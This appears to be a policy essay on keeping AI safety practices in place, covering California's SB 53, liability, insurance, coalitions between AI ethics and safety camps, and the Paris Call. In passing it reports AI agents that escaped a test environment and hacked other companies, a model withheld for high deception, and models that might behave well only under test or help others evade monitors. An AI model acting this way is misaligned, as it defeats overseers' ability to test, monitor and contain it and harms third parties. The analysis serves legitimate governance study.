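A legal duty can keep companies reporting incidents after their other motives weaken, but only the incidents it covers. OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 went well beyond what the law required. If companies came to see the legal minimum as enough, reporting would decline even if every company obeyed the law.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic now keeps separate documents for legal compliance (its Frontier Compliance Framework) and for its own commitments (the RSP). According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, when an incident occurs, staff check whether any law requires a report and consider whether other outreach is advisable, including under voluntary commitments. Considering other outreach goes beyond the legal minimum, but OpenAI decides what counts as advisable.

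SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep their legal framework separate from their voluntary one. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes under the law or risk a fine. Lawyers will therefore prefer to limit that document to promises the company is confident it can keep, and leave ambitious ones in the voluntary framework. If a company materially changes its legal framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could rewrite a voluntary framework without explanation, as companies have done before. But SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company could break the law by claiming to still use a voluntary safeguard it had dropped.

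*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that companies have a reason to meet specific rules but little reason to exceed them. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by letting each company write its own framework instead of prescribing tests. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 53's flexibility helps with evaluations, where a fixed test would soon be out of date. But the law defines reportable incidents for every company, so the risk that companies will do only what it requires is greater for reporting.

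In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law.

OpenAI may sincerely have concluded that the law was too weak, but it also stood to gain from a wider one. It had already disclosed a hack of this kind and was paying for monitoring that its rivals might not have, and a wider law would impose similar costs on them. That motive could help incident reporting last, because a company that reports incidents benefits if its competitors have to report theirs too. But OpenAI could lose interest in a wider law if it looked likely to hurt OpenAI more than its rivals.

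### Lawsuits last longer than headlines

People harmed by a company can sue it even after the public and legislators have lost interest. Liability therefore remains a motive for about as long as the danger of harm does. SB 53 doesn't remove this liability, because it adds to existing legal duties and its $1 million limit applies to state penalties, not victims' damages.

American courts usually apply a negligence rule, under which a company must pay if it caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Obeying regulations usually isn't enough to avoid liability. Industry standards therefore help keep a single company from dropping a safety test, but they help less when the whole industry drops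 it, because the standard then falls too.

In one of their hypothetical cases, a model writes a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought it plausible that existing law would hold the developer liable. Two years later, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, though they did far less damage.

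Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Weil prefers this rule because courts tend to ask narrow questions in negligence cases. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts to ask whether an AI company used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a model at all.

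Suppose that a safety test costs 2, would prevent an expected harm of 5, and no other company runs it. Under negligence, a company can probably skip the test without much legal risk. Under strict liability, it would save 2 by skipping the test but expect to pay 5 in damages, so it has reason to run it. That incentive remains even when the industry's standards decline. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to extend strict liability to new activities, so legislators would probably have to act.

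#### The harms that courts reach

Courts deal best with harm when they can identify the injured person and trace the injury to a product. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and violence while the company assured users it was safe. Florida sued under its law against unfair trade practices, but families can also sue over similar injuries.

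Someone whose bank password is stolen with the help of AI may never learn that AI was involved. A campaign of AI-generated lies during an election may cause no injury that a court would recognize. Courts also differ on whether a manufacturer must pay damages when a criminal misuses its product, as they have in lawsuits against gun makers.

Liability is weakest against the catastrophes that safety frameworks are mainly meant to prevent, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $500 billion takes a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $5 billion. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, a tenth of the harm. Liability would therefore support tests for everyday injuries more reliably than tests for engineered epidemics.

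Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but it can also discourage reporting, because a later plaintiff could use a written account of what went wrong. Aviation dealt with a similar conflict by limiting the penalties for people who report. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests, but it doesn't guarantee that filing one will protect a company from a lawsuit.

#### What insurers did about hacking

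A company that fears lawsuits can buy insurance, and insurers could in principle demand safeguards in return, year after year. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) found that companies selling insurance against hacking did little to reduce the risk.

Insurers knew little about how often attacks happened, because most companies did not have to report them and chose not to. Insurers judged a customer's security mainly through questionnaires, which missed important technical details, and set most premiums by revenue or industry. A company that improved its security often paid no less, so insurance gave it little reason to improve. An insurer that inspected customers more thoroughly risked losing them to one that asked fewer questions. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled the price for many customers.

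Insurers also often lacked good evidence about which safeguards worked, even from their own claims. The lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes did not want anyone to record which protections had been in place, in case the record came up in court, and this made it harder to learn from incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI, except for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to count. They therefore favor mandatory reporting, which would give insurers and governments better data. If they are right, insurance can't replace a reporting law, because insurers need the reports to know which safeguards to require.

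### Laws can lose their support too

A legal duty to report incidents may not last if support for the law depends on temporary alarm. California's Governor Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a less strict one, SB 53, a year later. In September 2026, after the hacks, he ordered new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). If alarm can lead a governor to tighten the rules, a successor might loosen them once the alarm fades.

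The more immediate threat has come from the federal government. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on many state AI rules in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That November a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed another attempt at a ban, in a defense bill (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)). In December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. States that did not comply risked losing federal broadband money, as Government Technology reported.

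A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and New York continued preparing to enforce its own. Congress, however, could override both New York's law and California's SB 53. The effect on reporting would depend on what replaced them. SB 53 already allows California to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is about as strict as its own. But if Congress blocked state laws without creating a federal duty, companies would be left with only their voluntary promises, including the accord that six of them signed with the president in September.

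A law can also remain in effect while officials stop enforcing it. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and New York's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act, which gives private citizens no right to sue, as IRMI explains. Bonta, California's current attorney general, has pursued OpenAI energetically, but a successor with other priorities would not have to. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Such units can keep a law enforced, but future budget cuts could shrink them, as NASA's budget cuts shrank the shuttle program's staff.

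Technical progress can also narrow a law's coverage. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models will fall outside the law even if its text stays the same. From January 2027, a state department must every year recommend updates to the definitions, but legislators don't have to adopt them.

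Even so, laws tend to last. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly passed or rejected since 1900. A proposal that wins 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.5%, so later differences between the two groups should mostly come from whether the proposals passed. He found that passing a policy raised its chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. He also found evidence that this was largely because people stopped paying attention to the issue after the vote.

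Fading attention could therefore help a reporting law survive, even though it endangers voluntary reporting. A company can quietly drop a voluntary practice once nobody is watching, but a law stays in force until someone puts its repeal on the agenda. AI laws may be less secure than the policies in this study, because wealthy companies and the federal government have stayed interested in them. The study also measured only whether policies remained in force, not how well officials enforced them. A reporting duty could easily remain law for decades while companies filed a few short reports a year and nobody checked them for omissions.

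## Would a coalition with different reasons keep a practice in place?

Some people who work on AI policy hope to build coalitions whose members want the same practice for different reasons, so that if one group lost interest, the others would still defend it. A reporting law, for example, does little good unless someone keeps insisting on honest reports, and few people stay interested in one problem for decades. Parents who campaign against unsafe chatbots may stop once their children grow up, and a governor who tightened the rules after a hack eventually leaves office. Whether a coalition would keep the practice in place depends on why its members joined, how much the practice costs, and whether the same event could discourage all of them at once.

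### Rawls and Sunstein on agreement

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, asked how a democracy can stay stable for generations although its citizens' religious and moral views conflict. One possible arrangement is a modus vivendi, which resembles a treaty between two rival states. The negotiators draft terms that neither state would gain by breaking, and each state keeps them out of self-interest, including its interest in a reputation for honoring treaties. But both remain ready to pursue their own goals at the other's expense, and may do so if conditions change.

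In an overlapping consensus, by contrast, each party supports the arrangement for moral reasons, though the reasons differ. Rawls imagines three groups that support the same basic freedoms. The first follows a religion that teaches toleration. The second holds a liberal philosophy like Kant's or Mill's, which covers all of life. The third has no such comprehensive theory but thinks the values of a fair democracy normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

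Rawls distinguishes the two kinds of agreement by asking whether a group would still support the arrangement if the group became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants fail this test. Both thought a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either side would have ended toleration once it was strong enough. Rawls kept the distinction in his 1993 book *Political Liberalism*. *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* explains that, on his account, moral support survives changes in the members' circumstances as well as in the distribution of power.

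For an AI company, the equivalent test is whether it would keep evaluating its models if no regulator, customer or competitor could penalize it for stopping. This test can come years after a company makes a promise. The largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a group with shared climate targets, around the change of administration in January 2025, which suggests that their membership had been a modus vivendi.

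Rawls was concerned with the basic institutions of a democracy, and people don't need a shared view of justice to agree on testing AI models for bioweapons risks. In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more modest kind of agreement, which he called incompletely theorized. The parties agree on what to do in a particular case without settling the theory behind it. For example, two judges may agree on a prison sentence even if one wants to deter other criminals and the other thinks the prisoner deserves it. The countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on why people have them.

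An agreement of this kind is easier to reach than an overlapping consensus, whose members share principles as well as conclusions. But it gives the parties less guidance when something new comes up. Two groups might agree to test models for help with biological weapons, one because it fears terrorism and the other because it fears human extinction. If a model then shows an unfamiliar ability, the groups have no shared principle for deciding whether to test for it too.

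### What the two camps both want

In AI, the hope for a coalition mostly concerns two groups of researchers and campaigners. One, usually called AI ethics, works on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. The other, usually called AI safety, works on future dangers, such as AI that escapes human control. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) objects to both names, because discrimination is a safety issue for the people it affects and many prominent moral philosophers who study AI worry about the far future. It also points out that many people fit neither description.

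Relations between the two camps became openly hostile in 2023, after an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Critics replied that the letter distracted from harms that were already happening. By then several researchers had proposed ways to cooperate. Seth Baum argued that measures against future catastrophes often have near-term benefits, so people can support them without being concerned about those catastrophes. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar case for common ground in 2019. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) discuss a narrower proposal by Stix and Maas for an alliance on a few shared concerns, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI.

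The argument for such a coalition begins with the claim that both camps want some of the same practices. The most systematic evidence comes from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, most of them from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. One of them then read the titles and abstracts of all 3,550 papers in random order and assigned each paper to up to three kinds of risk.

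Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh highlight seven kinds of risk that both AI safety and AI ethics study: AI systems that nobody can explain, badly specified systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, secrecy about training data, conditions that change after training, and malicious use. The two fields' abstracts have also become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the typical ethics paper. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that part of the recent convergence may come from AI writing tools, which make scientific papers sound more alike.

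Researchers who study the same problem may want different solutions. When ethics researchers ask for explanations, they often want something a person can act on after a computer has turned down their application. Safety researchers more often want to understand a model's internal workings so they can monitor and control it. A law that gave every rejected applicant an explanation would meet the ethics researchers' demand but do almost nothing for the safety researchers'. The study also covers only researchers, while a coalition strong enough to influence companies would need voters, customers, unions and politicians.

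The overlap looks more promising for the kinds of practice AI companies have already adopted, although the two camps would still disagree about some details.

| Practice | Reason based on present harms | Reason based on catastrophe | Likely disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by outsiders | Find discrimination and dangerous advice | Find help with weapons, deception of developers | Which tests get the time and money |
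| Incident reporting | Learn about injuries and violations of rights | Learn about near misses, such as escaped agents | Whether to report an event that hurt nobody |
| Limits on military use | Prevent wrongful killings and mass surveillance | Keep AI from controlling weapons | Whether to relax the limits as AI becomes more reliable |
| Limits on who may use a model | Prevent fraud and sexual abuse | Keep dangerous abilities from terrorists | Whether the limits give a few companies too much power |

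On this argument, each camp can support these practices for its own reasons. Sætra and Danaher compare the situation to a chemical company where one executive worries about spills and another about whether the business model has a future. Competent managers would work on both. But some critics reject any alliance. Sætra and Danaher quote the linguist Emily Bender, who said people focused on extinction were "not natural allies" of those concerned with real, short-term risks. Others link the interest in extinction to an ideology they consider rooted in eugenics. Critics who hold this view are unlikely to join a coalition, even if the two sides favor many of the same practices.

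Finally, the argument assumes that if one reason disappears, the others will be enough. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough for that use. Other people object to machines making decisions to kill, however reliable the machines are. A more reliable model could remove Amodei's reason, while the other objection would remain.

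But Anthropic decides what goes into its contracts, and most of the people with the other objection don't work there. If the company changed its mind, they could protest, take their business elsewhere or lobby for a law. A coalition partner outside the company protects a practice only to the extent that it can deter the company from abandoning it.

### The arithmetic of several motives

Suppose that three groups support a practice and that each has a 50% chance of still supporting it in five years. These odds are invented to show which assumptions matter. If any one group is enough to keep the practice going, it ends only when all three stop supporting it. If the groups decide independently, the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the practice has an 87.5% chance of lasting.

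| Groups needed to keep the practice | Chance of lasting if the groups are independent | Chance if all three rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 87.5% | 50% |
| Any two | 50% | 50% |
| All three | 12.5% | 50% |

The more a practice costs to run, the more groups must support it for the company to keep it. Under the keep-or-drop condition, suppose that each group's support is worth 4 a year to the company and that ending the practice would cost it 2. If the practice costs 5 a year to run, one group is enough, because 4 + 2 is more than 5. If it costs 9, the company needs two groups, and if it costs 13, it needs all three. A competitor that raised the running cost from 5 to 9 would cut the practice's chance of survival from 87.5% to 50%, even if no group changed its mind.

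A broad coalition is much better at protecting practices that impose a small burden than those that impose a large one. It may still be the only way to get a burdensome practice adopted, since no group could justify the burden alone. But when a practice needs every member's support, any member can end it by leaving.

It is just as important that the groups decide independently, and in AI it is doubtful that they do. A change of government can weaken federal pressure and also encourage investors to demand faster releases. Fear of losing a race with China can change the minds of officials, executives and staff in the same year. Suppose each of the three groups has a 50% chance of continuing to support a practice, and support from one group is enough to keep it. If the groups decide independently, the practice has an 87.5% chance of lasting. If one event decides for all three, the chance is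 50%. If these two cases are equally likely, the chance is about 69%.

Motives are most likely to be independent when they depend on different institutions. A family can sue in a state court whatever the White House's position on AI regulation, and a hospital that buys an AI system has its own patients to protect. Three campaign groups that rely on the same newspapers and donors offer less protection than three independent groups would.

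Even an independent coalition weakens over time. If each group faces the same odds for another five years and no group that left returns, each has only a 25% chance of remaining after ten years. The chance that at least one remains is about 58%. That is still much better than the 25% for a practice with a single supporter, but a coalition meant to last for decades has to keep recruiting.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a group that loses interest will turn against the practice instead of just leaving. Fear of catastrophe, for example, can persuade a company to drop a safeguard to stay ahead of less careful rivals. In the example with a running cost of 5, suppose one group stays, one leaves and the third now opposes the practice with a weight of 4. Its opposition cancels out the remaining group's support, which leaves only the removal cost of 2. That is less than the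 running cost, so the company drops the practice even though one group still wants it.

### Can an agreement based on self-interest last?

AI companies bargain mainly from self-interest, so a coalition that includes them looks more like a treaty than an overlapping consensus. On this view, a company will leave as soon as it is strong enough to ignore its partners, and having many of them only hides the problem.

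Rawls thought a modus vivendi could become firmer over time. After the Reformation, people accepted religious toleration reluctantly, because the alternative was endless civil war. But most people's religious and moral views are loose enough that they can come to value an arrangement without asking whether it follows from everything else they believe. If they later notice a conflict, they may well adjust their other beliefs and keep the arrangement. He also assumed that people are willing to do their part when they are reasonably sure others will, and that trust grows as cooperation keeps succeeding.

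Engineers at an AI company who began testing models because lawyers told them to may similarly come to think it wrong to release an untested model, much as Allport thought a means could become an end. But the process Rawls described takes generations, and the oldest frontier safety framework is only three years old. The process also requires evidence that others are cooperating, and an AI company can't see how thoroughly a competitor tests its models as easily as people could see whether their neighbors tolerated them.

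Some political scientists, including Adam Przeworski and Barry Weingast, offer a different reply, with models in which self-interest alone can hold a democracy together. A party that loses an election accepts the result because it expects to win a later one. Citizens defend one another's rights because they expect the same help in return, so a government that breaks the rules faces resistance from more than its immediate victims. The comparison with a treaty leaves this out, because citizens agree in advance to a system in which power changes hands, while rival states have no common government.

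This could apply to AI companies too. The company with the best model this year may be behind next year, so it could want rules that protect it in both positions. Everyone would have to be able to check that the rules were being followed, and the members would have to defend them together. American nuclear companies had something close to this, because INPO could inspect every plant and a regulator backed it. The rules could then last without the companies coming to support them for moral reasons, at least as long as the companies expected to keep needing one another's cooperation.

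An AI company may not share that expectation. In a democracy, the governing party knows it will probably lose power at some point, but a company might believe that a model able to improve itself would give it a permanent lead. It would then have little reason to obey rules it had valued mainly as protection from a future rival, just when the rest of the world most needed those rules to hold.

### The Paris Call and the problem of thin agreement

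A coalition can also stay together by agreeing on very little. Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The official text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitting the company Sakana AI.

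The companies had quite different reasons to sign. They included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked four months earlier. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and they include several competitors that could make safety practices more expensive for the signatories.

Some of the commitments are fairly specific. Developers promised to have ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. The signers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make it easier to notice when a company's testing declined.

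The commitments are weaker where they could burden developers more. A general passage calls for independent third-party evaluation, but the passage on what developers must do qualifies this twice. According to Government.nl, developers will support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outsiders little access today could argue that this is its existing practice.

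Incident reporting shows the same pattern. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) mentions an urgent need for "tangible and immediate results" on reporting, among other subjects. Its signers committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but only in general terms. On how companies and governments would report incidents to one another, they only recognized the value of strengthening existing arrangements and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Stanciuc notes that the Call sets no shared limits on risk, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak.

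In the kind of agreement Sunstein described, people agree on what to do without having to agree on why. The Paris signers agreed on reasons, such as protecting citizens and building trust, but left much of what to do undecided. Such an agreement can last indefinitely without protecting any practice, because it contains almost no commitments that a company could be caught dropping.

Even with a precise promise, a coalition would need to agree on how to judge the evidence. Rawls wrote that agreeing on principles is "worthless" unless people also agree on how to assess whether anyone has met them. Anthropic had this problem with biology, where its models passed the quick tests but nobody could establish how dangerous they were. Members might all agree that a company should hold back a dangerous model but disagree about whether a particular model is dangerous, and the company that built it would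 benefit most from the doubt.

The Paris signers promised to develop a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. If they produce one, it could supply the missing rules of evidence. Vague promises have led to firmer ones before. Most companies that promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks did so, and California later made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. The Paris Call should be judged mainly by whether its framework includes an evaluation result that would oblige a signer to delay a profitable model.

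### Would today's practices catch tomorrow's dangers?

A coalition protects the practices that its members have in common, and these may not be the ones that matter most later. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found several risks that almost only safety researchers study, such as AI systems that collude with one another, systems that improve themselves, and models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. Ethics researchers have their own subjects, such as software that manages workers and automated decisions that nobody can appeal. A coalition that supported only what both fields study would leave out all of these.

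Suppose a company tests its chatbot mainly because families have sued over suicides. It will become good at checking how the chatbot talks to a distressed teenager. This is valuable, but the company would learn little from it about whether the same model would hide its abilities from testers or help other models get around their monitors. The company could keep these tests for twenty years, satisfy every supporter, and still miss a model that was trying to escape.

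Tests for present harms usually assume that a model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. A chatbot that gives bad advice will normally give it during the test too. But OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of high levels of deception, and a deceptive model might behave well only while someone is testing it. Good results on these tests could therefore mislead managers, who may take them as proof that a model is safe in general.

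Much of what a company builds to address present harms can serve other purposes. It hires testers, gives outsiders access, keeps records, and gets used to delaying a release when test results are bad. A company that has never delayed a product over a small danger will probably find it harder to do so over a large one. Writing new tests for an experienced team is also much quicker than creating the team after a danger has appeared.

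How much a practice adopted for near-term reasons helps with later dangers depends on the practice. OpenAI introduced its monitoring after a real hack, but the monitoring checks for the kind of behavior people fear from more capable models. Filters against help with biological weapons also address a later danger directly, as long as the company updates them. Age checks do almost nothing about a model that escapes human control, although they may be well worth keeping to protect teenagers.

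A coalition could reduce the mismatch by agreeing on how to add new tests as well as which tests to run today. Sætra and Danaher suggest ordinary risk management, in which people chart each risk by how likely and how harmful it is. Discrimination might go down as very likely and moderately harmful, and extinction as unlikely but extremely harmful. The company then decides whether to accept each risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it.

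A risk chart would at least make a company consider dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, but the company can put a risk on the chart and then decide to accept it. Sætra and Danaher also acknowledge that some critics see choosing and measuring risks as political, so the chart would shift some of the disagreement to those choices rather than end it. A rule reserving a fixed share of testing time for dangers that have not yet hurt anyone would be cruder but harder to argue away.

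### Backlash and competition for attention

In 2022 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of another danger in tying the two kinds of work together. If most people know alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) only as the reason a chatbot refuses harmless requests, they may turn against all of it, including research meant to prevent a catastrophe. An unpopular product restriction would then reduce support for a different practice.

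Companies loosen restrictions that annoy their customers, as OpenAI did with its mental-health rules for adults. But OpenAI kept testing whether its models help with weapons and cyberattacks, so the annoyance apparently did not affect those tests. This is only one case, and customers who dislike refusals may not know that the tests exist. A backlash among politicians could be more damaging, since they can repeal several safety rules in a single law.

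A company could keep the practices separate, with their own names, rules and budgets, so that it can drop an unpopular restriction without touching its weapons tests. But this would lose some of the coalition's benefit, because people who care about chatbots and teenagers and people who care about weapons would have less reason to defend each other's practices. It makes most sense to combine practices that both groups need, such as outside access to models, and to keep disputed product rules separate.

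Some people who work on present harms have the opposite worry, that attention to catastrophe will push their concerns aside. AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* says the organization takes long-term risks seriously but objects to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. It mainly objects to calculations like the following. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future and a project lowers the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. By this calculation, the project is worth 10 million lives. Hardly any present injustice would count for as much, and someone can always make the number larger by imagining more future people.

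AlgorithmWatch concludes that the two perspectives are structurally at odds because "one framework is designed to override the other." A person who reasons this way would support work on discrimination only while it was useful or required little sacrifice, which makes the alliance what Rawls calls a modus vivendi. Rawls had a similar doubt about utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximize total welfare, because a utilitarian might restrict some people's freedom if that raised the total. But he hoped that utilitarians could support basic freedoms indirectly, as a means to the greatest welfare.

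The objection is strong against people who rely on that calculation, but many who fear an AI catastrophe don't need to rely on it. A catastrophe within a few decades would kill people who are alive today, so those who expect one can oppose it for the same reasons they oppose any other mass killing. They can also believe that everyone has a right to fair treatment now. Rawls's test concerns a separate question, which is whether they would still spend money on fair treatment if they controlled the whole budget.

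There is limited evidence that attention to catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms. AlgorithmWatch cites $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, but this doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to present harms. Stronger evidence is that companies' safety frameworks put less emphasis on non-consensual intimate images than on weapons of mass destruction. Yet Character.AI and OpenAI both tightened their rules for minors between 2024 and 2026, when warnings about catastrophe were common. Lawsuits evidently kept the companies' attention on minors' safety.

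Talk of extinction can also help companies. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* points out that such talk makes their products sound immensely powerful, which attracts investors and recruits, and that it can shape regulation in their favor. Some people in AI ethics want the other camp to acknowledge this before they cooperate. That seems a small concession, since a person can admit that a warning is convenient for a company and still believe it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a related risk, that people will invoke the other camp's concerns as cover without changing what they do.

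Trust between the camps may matter less if a rule protects the interests of both. The EU's reporting duty covers violations of fundamental rights as well as serious cybersecurity breaches. People who care about only one of these have a reason to defend the rule, and neither camp could remove the other's part without reopening the law to amendment and putting its own part at risk.
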